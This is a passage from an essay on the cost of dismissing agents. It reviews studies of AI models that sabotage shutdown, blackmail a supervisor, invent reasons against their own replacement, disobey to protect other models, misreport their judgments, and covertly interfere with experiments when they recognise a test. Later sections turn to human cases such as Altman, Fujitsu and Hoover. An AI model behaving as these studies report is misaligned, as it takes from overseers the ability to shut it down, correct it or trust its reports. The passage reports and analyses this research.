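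Anthropic later reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training a model on documents about its intended character and stories about well-behaved AI, all unrelated to the blackmail scenario. If stories can largely remove the behaviour, other stories may well have helped to cause it, though the training could also have suppressed a tendency with a different origin.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

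Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simpler test in which a model working through maths problems learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

Palisade then tested 13 models with several wordings. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow a shutdown. With an instruction to allow it in the user's message, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent with the added statement that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but it was 2 per cent with wording that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

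*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the results of a similar test, which Google DeepMind researchers built for their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
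| That shutdown took priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after handing in its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates how badly Gemini behaved, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. If a model never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate in that set-up is probably below 0.3 per cent.

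Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive did. The user had asked for answers to the maths problems, and a model that shut down could not deliver them. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to measure one.

Palisade's follow-up runs weaken that explanation but do not refute it. Grok 4 usually resisted shutdown even when told to allow it with the task unfinished, which is a fairly clear instruction. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the most resistant model, so its perfect scores do not cover that model. When its researchers tried Palisade's wordings in their own set-up, models complied less than they did with Google DeepMind's wordings.

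The position of the instruction also mattered. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent in one version of the test, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. In that version, according to News Ghana, Palisade had put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and normally outranks the user's message. Neither reading predicts this well, because a model that was merely confused about priorities should have complied more often, and one with a strong drive to survive should not have given way to one sentence from the user.

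According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, Palisade also found more resistance to shutdown when it told models that they would never run again. The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or to finish their task, which they could not resume if they never ran again.

### Why an unfinished task matters

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's results. The models were doing harmless maths, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained when the instructions were clear came from a single model. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think this shows they would resist when the result would be a catastrophe.

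In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that the models were still reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, because they worked out that staying on would help with their task and merely gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Someone replied that this was reasoning about one task, and that they saw no evidence in the test of a general tendency to stay on. A member of Palisade's team has since agreed that the behaviour comes largely from a push to complete tasks.

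A model's tendency to press on with a task is still a problem for a principal. The mill owner is most likely to stop her grain-buying program in the middle of a bad order, so it doesn't help her much that models shut down when told to after they have finished. She can tell the program in advance that shutdown comes first, but she has to find wording that works and put it in the right place. Google DeepMind accepts that unclear instructions could lead to harmful accidents when models work as agents.

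### The same decision in two roles

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation in the advice models give. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement.

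A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but recommended switching when it played the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models often invented switching costs when they faced replacement and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement.

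Reluctance to switch for a small gain can be sensible, so the models were also asked to judge as outsiders. Models in the role of the replacement generally agreed with their outsider judgments, but the most biased models often disagreed with theirs when they were the system in use. At least one model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly kept the old system as an outsider when the gain was small, so its inconsistency came from promoting itself as the replacement.

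Here too, an instruction reduced self-preservation bias. When Migliarini and colleagues told a version of the Qwen3 model to accept replacement, its rate of bias fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. They take the remaining bias as a sign that self-preservation competes with instructions, but models also fail to follow instructions that have nothing to do with survival.

A model can score low without showing good judgement. In a version of the test that used real models and their published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse results. An owner could easily replace such a model, but couldn't rely on its advice about whether to do so.

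### Newer Claude models

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025, has blackmailed anyone in its agentic misalignment test. It attributes the earlier failures to safety training that was mostly ordinary chat, which did not prepare models to act with tools.

Training on good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When Anthropic rewrote those examples to include reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma, achieved the same improvement. This is encouraging because the test was unlike those examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial versions of the test, scored close to zero on blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

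### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* examines whether a model will help shut down another model. In one scenario, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The researchers told models about their past dealings with the other model but never asked them to protect it.

All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model. They did so more often if that model had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present.

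Self-preservation does not explain why a model would protect another model, and neither does the other usual explanation, pursuit of the assigned task, because the protection obstructed that task. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggest models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". A principal therefore has less reason to rely on a second AI system to shut down the first.

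*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in models asked to judge other models' conduct. The judges read transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether that model had complied. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that an honest answer would help to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong answer in 74.4 per cent of 90 calls. The figure was 3.3 per cent when they reversed the stated consequence.

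Because the transcripts stayed the same, the difference shows that the stated consequence changed the answers. That consequence concerned the values of future models, not whether a particular model keeps running. The researchers also chose refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so the lower rates among other companies' models do not show that those models are more honest.

### Models that recognise a test

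A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Anthropic did not publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on the blackmail scenario and two other scenarios because the model often said it was being tested. In a passage of its report quoted by Willison, the company says it does not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. Anthropic's run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, so those scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

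Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test can miss runs in which it recognizes one silently. Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to the Anthropic report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply. It failed less often after an advance warning, but it considered this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures. Some of its resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve what it treated as a trick question.

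Lynch and colleagues ran a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 times through a simulated project in which they gave it reasons to object. It secretly interfered with an experiment in 11 runs, including 7 of the 12 in which it mentioned a test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test made any difference. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly in 20 runs each, but a model that does so in 10 per cent of runs on average would still have about one chance in eight of getting through 20 without interfering.

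Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, inside the company, the model tried to get around restrictions or use a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. In those cases it was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. This fits the reading that obedience to a task causes most of the misbehaviour. But users seldom threaten a model with replacement, and monitoring can miss misconduct that a model hides.

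### Separating survival from the task

The evidence from the maths tests suggests that models resist shutdown to finish their task rather than to survive. This explanation fits the blackmail runs without a goal conflict less well. In those runs, the models may have been following the script of a familiar story. To compare these explanations, researchers would have to vary separately what happens to the model, what happens to its task and how dramatic the story is.

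A test with two versions could help show whether the mill's buying program resists shutdown to finish its task or to preserve itself. In both versions, the program is halfway through an order and has no instruction about priorities. In the first, the owner says that she will delete it permanently and a better program will complete the order. In the second, she says that she will switch it off overnight and restart it in the morning, but the order will lapse. A program that aims to complete the order should resist only the overnight shutdown, while one that tends to preserve itself should resist only the deletion. If the program resists only when the emails also contain an affair and a deadline, it is probably imitating a familiar kind of story.

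Google DeepMind's runs did not include this comparison. Its researchers told models about permanent replacement only alongside a clear order to comply, and the shutdown after the task was an ordinary one. The test of advice needs another control, in which the model plays a salesman for someone else's system. If it defends that system just as strongly, it is playing a part rather than protecting itself.

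The answer would affect what the owner should do. If the program resists only to get the order completed, she can tell it that its replacement will complete the purchase. If it tends to keep itself running, that assurance will not help, and she will need a way to cut it off without its cooperation.

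## Organisations that depended on the agent they wanted to dismiss

An agent that hasn't disabled any off switch can still be hard to dismiss if the principal needs its work or the people who would leave with it. In each of the five cases below, the principal had some lawful way to remove an executive, an official or a supplier. OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman within five days, and the US government kept most of its contracts with SpaceX. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu in 2026. The Defense Department took seven months to stop using Claude, and New York's governors took decades to remove Robert Moses.

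### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Investors had no vote, and a majority of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time. Four directors dismissed him on 17 November, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

The directors replaced Altman the same day with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, but keeping the staff was harder. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any colleague who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take him back.

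Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, described their side in October 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and had waited to act until Altman's friends no longer dominated the board. He kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal, but no merger followed. By Monday he had signed the staff's letter.

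Another of the four, Helen Toner, gave a similar account in a 2024 podcast. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, and that the directors told almost nobody of their plan because they were sure he would undermine them once he suspected it. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 essay, Altman called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and complained of being fired without warning. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

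The secrecy probably stopped Altman from organising against the directors beforehand. It also stopped the directors from asking senior staff how they would react, or from preparing an explanation that might have persuaded those staff. The directors therefore had to guess the consequences of dismissing him, and they misjudged them.

Microsoft's offer did most to weaken the directors' position. Engineers who would otherwise have resigned into unemployment could now move to Microsoft with their colleagues. Nobody knows how many would have gone, because the directors gave in first, and signing a letter is easy when almost everyone else has signed. But OpenAI could not have carried on normally after losing even half its engineers. The directors did win some concessions. Altman stayed off the new board at first and accepted an independent investigation, and one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo,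 kept his seat.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

The UK's state-owned Post Office could dismiss Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, by letting its contract expire. Fujitsu supplies Horizon, the system that runs the tills and accounts in Post Office branches. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and hundreds of subpostmasters, who run the branches, were wrongly convicted of stealing between 1999 and 2015, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause these false shortfalls. The Post Office shares the blame, since it prosecuted many of the subpostmasters and defended the system in court.

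The Post Office has had an unusually strong reason to replace Fujitsu, but its branches cannot trade without Horizon, and a new system has to handle postage, banking and bill payments correctly from its first day in each branch. The Post Office abandoned one replacement project with IBM in the 2010s, then spent years building its own system before deciding to buy one instead. It still needed Fujitsu after each failure, and the latest extension of Fujitsu's contract runs to the end of March 2027.

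The Post Office has now divided the job between two companies. Accenture, a consulting firm, will take over running Horizon for £322.8 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). The Post Office delayed signing the contract for new tills three times, but OneView Commerce (2026), an American maker of software for shops, announced on 24 August that it had been signed. The contract is worth £141 million before VAT, and OneView will introduce the tills in phases.

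This plan lets the Post Office leave Fujitsu while it still uses Horizon. That should make leaving easier, because Accenture can keep Horizon running if the new tills are late. But Accenture has to learn a system more than 25 years old from the company it is replacing. Until it has done so, Fujitsu can decline to extend the contract again, and the Post Office might then be unable to open its branches.

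It is hard to say how much of the delay came from dependence and how much from poor management. A buyer that ran its projects better might have left years earlier. But each failed project made leaving more expensive, because the Post Office paid for the attempt and then had to start again with older equipment.

The rest of the British government has been in a similar but milder position. Fujitsu said it had voluntarily paused bids for new government contracts, but LBC reports that the company still seeks renewals and new work from existing customers. One such renewal is a £61 million contract for a system that processes tax returns. The pause therefore covers the work that the government could most easily have given to another supplier.

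### The US government and SpaceX

Federal contracts commonly let the US government cancel for its own convenience if it pays the contractor's costs. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to use that power against Musk's companies, writing that ending their contracts and subsidies would be an easy way to save billions. Musk replied that his rocket company, SpaceX, would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately.

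In June 2025, SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, and the armed forces relied on the company's rockets to launch many of their satellites. NASA had tried to avoid depending on one company by hiring both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts. Boeing's Starliner first took a crew to the station in June 2024, but its thrusters malfunctioned, and NASA brought the two astronauts home on a Dragon the following March. Boeing was therefore not yet a usable replacement.

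Musk withdrew his threat within hours. Carrying it out would have cost SpaceX a lot of revenue and given the government a strong reason to pay for a rival. Carrying out Trump's threat would also have harmed the government. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that administration officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Defense Department and NASA to eliminate.

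Neither threat was very credible, but Musk's could have done harm sooner. He could have grounded Dragon in a day, whereas the government would have needed years to replace it. The printer described by Klein and colleagues had the same advantage over the newspaper. No working alternative to Dragon appeared that summer, so the government still depended on it after the quarrel ended.

### The US Defense Department and Anthropic

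The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was free to replace Anthropic with another supplier, and neither side disputed this. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

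Replacing Claude was difficult because it had become part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the department uses to organise its intelligence. A former senior defence official recalled concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. The change was harder still because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order to stop using Claude. Staff who are used to a model may also resist giving it up.

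Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He told them that he had many other vendors to choose from, and gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. A principal confident in its other vendors would have had little reason to make the second threat, which implied that Claude was too valuable to lose even though the first implied that it was too dangerous to keep.

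Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, but required it to keep serving the department during the phase-out. A memorandum of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

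Other agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Defense Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately and that the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. These agencies were under the same order and had the same supplier, but they depended on Claude less.

On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that classified work would soon follow. The department told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after the order and about five weeks after its own deadline. It did not explain the delay. People familiar with the matter said staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

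Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. He has an interest in saying so, since his company sells the platform. He listed replacements from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run themselves because its parameters are public. If he is right, the department overestimated what it would lose by giving up Claude, but removing it was still a real burden.

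Officials had also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the California ruling, the government had largely dropped that argument. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. It fought back through public criticism and the courts.

It sued in two of them. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Department of War's "supply-chain risk" designation while the case continued, partly because doing so would have made the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges who refused to keep hotel managers in place had reasoned similarly.

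In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the department could choose another vendor, but held that the wider measures unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government and denied it a fair process beforehand. On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the department under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Washington one covers "any person". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

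On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request. The dispute is over what else the Department of War may do to a supplier it no longer wants, since it can stop buying from Anthropic whatever the court decides.

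### Robert Moses and his bondholders

Robert Moses built many of New York's parks, bridges and motorways between the 1920s and the 1960s without ever winning an election. Mayors and governors appointed him to about a dozen posts. They could dismiss him from some of these at will, but others had fixed terms that the official who had appointed him could not simply end early. The best-known account is Robert Caro's biography, *The Power Broker* (1974), which is hostile to Moses but draws on hundreds of interviews.

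Moses's strongest position was at the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public body that collected tolls and borrowed against them. He wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with its bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so the legislature that had created the authority could not easily take those powers back while bonds were outstanding. A 1937 change in the law let the authority keep issuing new bonds, so it never had to pay off all its debt.

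Robert Moses protected several of his New York posts by threatening to resign. Mayors usually gave way, because letting him go would have meant explaining the decision to newspapers that admired him and finishing half-built projects without him. Fiorello La Guardia eventually answered one of these threats with a pad of printed resignation forms that needed only the name of the post and the date.

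Like a principal's threat to dismiss, an agent's threat to resign works if the other side would lose more by letting the relationship end than by giving in. But it also lets the principal accept the resignation of an agent he might have had no power to dismiss, and avoid the blame for dismissing him. An agent who often threatens to resign therefore depends on every new mayor or governor valuing him as highly as the last one did.

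In 1962 Robert Moses was nearly 74 and needed Governor Nelson Rockefeller's approval to stay on past the normal retirement age. When Rockefeller asked him to hand the chairmanship of the state parks council to the governor's brother Laurance, Moses threatened to resign from all his state posts, and Rockefeller accepted. Rockefeller had just won re-election and had money of his own, while quarrels over slum clearance had damaged Moses's reputation. The protest that Moses must have expected was too weak to bring him back.

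Moses still controlled Triborough. In 1968 Rockefeller merged it into a new transport authority, and the bondholders' trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, sued to defend their contracts. David, another of the governor's brothers, ran the bank. The two men settled the case, and the bondholders received slightly higher interest. Moses had supported the merger because he believed he would have a leading role in it, but he became a consultant with no real authority.

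The bond contracts had protected him for thirty years, but only because the bondholders' interests happened to match his. They wanted to be repaid, and once the state offered them a little more money, they had no reason to insist that he run the bridges. A third party's contract can protect an agent well until someone buys out the third party. His protection might have lasted longer if thousands of scattered bondholders had each had to agree, with no trustee able to settle for them.

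### What each principal stood to lose

The dismissal cost has three parts, and they weighed differently in each case.

| Agent | Weakness of the replacement | Cost of switching | Harm in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Lacked the staff's support | Small for the post itself | Most of the staff might leave |
| Fujitsu | Did not know Horizon | Very high, in every branch | Could refuse another extension |
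| SpaceX | No reliable American spacecraft | Years of development | Could withdraw Dragon |
| Anthropic | Probably modest, but disputed | Seven months' work in wartime | Lawsuits and public criticism |
| Moses | Less experienced | Moderate, with projects unfinished | Angry newspapers, then a bondholders' suit |

Time and money can make it easier to switch agents. The Defense Department used its seven months to bring in other models, and the Post Office is paying two companies to take over from one. A long phase-out was fairly safe for the department because Anthropic could not interfere with the installed models. Giving Altman six months' notice would have been much more dangerous for OpenAI's directors, because he could have used the time to win over staff and investors. Before announcing a departure date, a principal should therefore find out what the agent could do with the extra time.

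Buying a spare system does not help if the danger is that people will leave with the agent. OpenAI's directors would have needed to know which colleagues would stay, and to give them a reason to stay. Rockefeller was lucky that age, scandal and a friendly trustee reduced the harm Moses could do, but he also waited for them before acting.

### The dismissals nobody hears about

These cases are a poor guide to how often dismissal fails, because a principal who replaces an important agent without trouble rarely makes the news. Suppose 1,000 organisations try to dismiss an important agent in a year and 50 of the attempts go badly wrong. If journalists report 45 of the failures and only five of the 950 successes, 90% of the reported attempts are failures, although the true failure rate is 5%.

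The Anthropic dispute includes some of the successful dismissals that usually go unrecorded. Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days, and their emails entered the court record only because the Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic led to a lawsuit. Failures to dismiss can also go unrecorded, since a board that decides it cannot do without its chief executive usually keeps quiet about it.

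Famous cases also tend to involve unusually powerful agents, such as a supplier that owns a country's only dependable spacecraft or an official whose powers are written into bonds. To estimate how often ordinary dependence blocks a dismissal, a researcher would have to choose a set of contracts before their outcomes were known, follow all of them, and ask the buyers each year whether they had wanted to leave.

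## Officials protected by the secrets they held

An official who would be easy to replace may still be hard to dismiss if he knows something that could ruin his superior. J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation for 48 years under eight presidents, and many people thought his files kept him in office. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, filmed himself paying bribes that kept his president in power. Joseph Fouché, Napoleon's police minister, also collected secrets, but Napoleon dismissed him twice.

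### When a secret protects its holder

Suppose the mill's manager discovers that the owner has been evading tax. The owner would lose £100,000 if the tax office found out, and a better manager would be worth £20,000 to her. She is better off keeping him if she thinks there is more than one chance in five that he would report her after a dismissal. He doesn't have to threaten her, or even intend to report her, because her decision depends on what she believes he would do.

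An official who knows a damaging secret about his principal is protected only while he keeps it. Once he has reported her, she has nothing more to fear from him and can dismiss him the next day. He also loses his protection if her accountant reports her first.

If the manager falsified the books for the owner, reporting her would expose him to prosecution as well. He would be foolish to report her while he has a good job, but dismissal leaves him with less to lose and makes his threat more believable. The AI model that threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair in Anthropic's shutdown test did not risk prosecution. The owner can reduce the danger by leaving the manager something to lose, such as a pension. Paying him for his silence is riskier, because the payment is itself a secret and he can ask for more next year.

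### Hoover's office files

Hoover, who became director in 1924, kept some files in his own office, apart from the FBI's central records. They included material on the private lives of politicians and other prominent people. Theoharis and Schipper, in *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File*, made one set available to researchers on microfilm. After Hoover died, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed another set, which she described as personal correspondence.

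In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies. The Church Committee found that White House officials had requested and obtained politically useful information from the FBI, including details of opponents' personal lives. Some asked for "name checks", in which the FBI searched its existing files. The committee considered name checks especially damaging because nobody verified allegations that had been in the files for years.

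Presidents and their staff feared Hoover's files but also used them. Every request gave Hoover leverage over the White House, because he could prove that someone there had made it.

### The retirement that Johnson cancelled

Federal law would have made Hoover retire in January 1965, the month he turned 70. On 8 May 1964, President Johnson exempted him "for an indefinite period of time" in *Executive Order 11154* (1964). In his *Remarks Honoring J. Edgar Hoover on His 40th Anniversary as Director* (1964), Johnson called Hoover a hero to millions, a close friend for almost 30 years and a neighbour for 19.

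Without the order, Hoover would have left on a known date, and no one would have had to dismiss him. After the order, any president who wanted a new director had to remove a famous man and explain why. The exemption also gave Hoover a reason to please the White House, since a president could presumably cancel it.

### Nixon's failed attempt

By 1971 President Nixon thought Hoover was too old for the job and wanted him to resign while his reputation was still high, before he became an issue in the 1972 election. The Nixon Library's *Conversation No. 587-3* transcribes a meeting on 8 October with Attorney General John Mitchell and John Ehrlichman, a senior White House aide. Nixon told them he had already raised the matter with Hoover, who had offered to resign if Nixon thought that keeping him would really harm the president's re-election. Hoover had also mentioned his support in Congress.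 Nixon took the offer as a polite refusal.

Hoover was then searching for the records of wiretaps on journalists and on the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. William Sullivan, a senior FBI official whom Hoover had just forced out, had given them to Robert Mardian, an assistant attorney general. Ehrlichman had gathered from Mardian that Hoover felt insecure without a copy, because the wiretaps were illegal and the records gave him leverage over Nixon and Mitchell. The three men agreed to move the records to a White House safe.

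This is the best evidence on the tapes that Nixon's circle regarded Hoover's secrets as a weapon. But it is second-hand, and taking the records away did not make Nixon willing to dismiss Hoover. He expected a public uproar if he did. He also worried that Hoover might leave with "a blast", but thought him too patriotic to do it, and Mitchell agreed.

Nixon sounded more anxious on 25 October, in the Nixon Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting in the Oval Office*. He had read a memo on Hoover by G. Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent on the White House staff, and thought it made a stronger case for leaving Hoover alone than for removing him. He said Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me", though he again doubted that Hoover would want to.

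Nixon also brought up several times the difficulty of getting the Senate to approve a successor. Under a 1968 law, the next director would be the first to need the Senate's approval. Nixon expected senators to ask about wiretapping and civil rights, and to call a candidate such as Patrick Gray his stooge. The law was meant to give Congress more control over the FBI, but it also made Nixon more reluctant to replace the director.

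His solution was for Hoover to announce a resignation effective in January 1973, after the election, so that the winner could choose the next director. Ehrlichman worried that a departing director would find it hard to keep discipline, but added that everyone knew Hoover would leave eventually. Hoover never made the announcement and died in office on 2 May 1972. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 334-36* lists his death among the subjects Nixon discussed with his chief of staff that afternoon.

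Sullivan had carried out Nixon's instructions for the wiretaps, and on 25 October Nixon asked whether he would "rat on us". Ehrlichman said it depended on how they treated him. Nixon replied that they had better do something for him, and they discussed finding him other work. Neither man mentioned a threat from Sullivan. Sullivan's knowledge had not protected him from Hoover, but it made Nixon want to keep him content.

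### Blackmail or popularity

In her biography *G-Man* (2022), the historian Beverly Gage emphasises Hoover's popularity, his allies in both parties and his usefulness to the presidents he served, whereas many people have believed that he ruled Washington by blackmail. She does not deny that the FBI used secrets against people. In 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter threatening to expose his private life, and Gage later found an uncensored copy. But King had no power to dismiss Hoover, so the letter is poor evidence of how Hoover kept his job.

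The episode that best fits the blackmail account took place in 1962. In February Hoover told Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, that the FBI knew of telephone calls between the White House and Judith Campbell, who was also seeing a Chicago gangster. On 22 March Hoover had lunch with President Kennedy, and the White House telephone logs show no calls between the president and Campbell after that day. Kennedy, now aware of what Hoover knew, kept him as director. But a loyal police chief would also have warned a president about a friend with ties to organised crime, and Kennedy's narrow election win gave him good reason to avoid a fight with a popular director.

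Gage's account explains the 1964 waiver better. Johnson was about to face an election, Hoover was an old friend, and the FBI supplied him with political information. Johnson might also have feared the files, but he had enough reason to sign without that. Her account also explains most of what Nixon said in October 1971. Even if Hoover had held no secret files, Nixon would still have faced angry conservative voters and a hard fight in the Senate.

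Hoover's popularity and the secrets he held also strengthened each other. Voters would have been more likely to believe an accusation from a man they admired than from a disgraced official trying to save his job. The tapes suggest that Hoover's secrets made Nixon more cautious about a dismissal he already expected to be too damaging.

### A ten-year limit

In 1976 Congress limited the FBI director to a single ten-year term. The president can still dismiss the director at any time, whereas for-cause protection would restrict the reasons for removal. The limit mainly helps a president who would rather not dismiss the director, because a departure at the end of the term needs no explanation.

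The retirement age had offered the same advantage until Johnson waived it, which took only his signature. Extending the ten-year term takes an act of Congress. Congress passed one in 2011, giving Robert Mueller two more years at President Obama's request.

Mueller is the only director since 1976 to complete ten years. William Webster moved to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1987, and Louis Freeh resigned in 2001. President Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 after an internal report accused him of misusing official travel and other benefits. President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, after Trump announced he would nominate someone else.

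Comey's dismissal shows that an official's secrets can hurt a president without protecting the official. Comey had kept notes of his private conversations with Trump, and after Trump fired him, he had a friend describe one of them to a newspaper. He later testified that he had hoped this would lead to a special counsel, an outside prosecutor who would take over the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Justice Department appointed one within days. Either Trump did not expect the notes to come out or he thought the risk was worth taking.

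Under a ten-year limit, a director cannot stay for 48 years merely because each president prefers to leave the removal to the next. A director can still collect many secrets in ten years.

### Montesinos and his videotapes

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 without an established party. Montesinos, a former army officer who had later worked as a lawyer for drug dealers, became his adviser and ran the intelligence service. Montesinos controlled military promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top posts in the armed forces.

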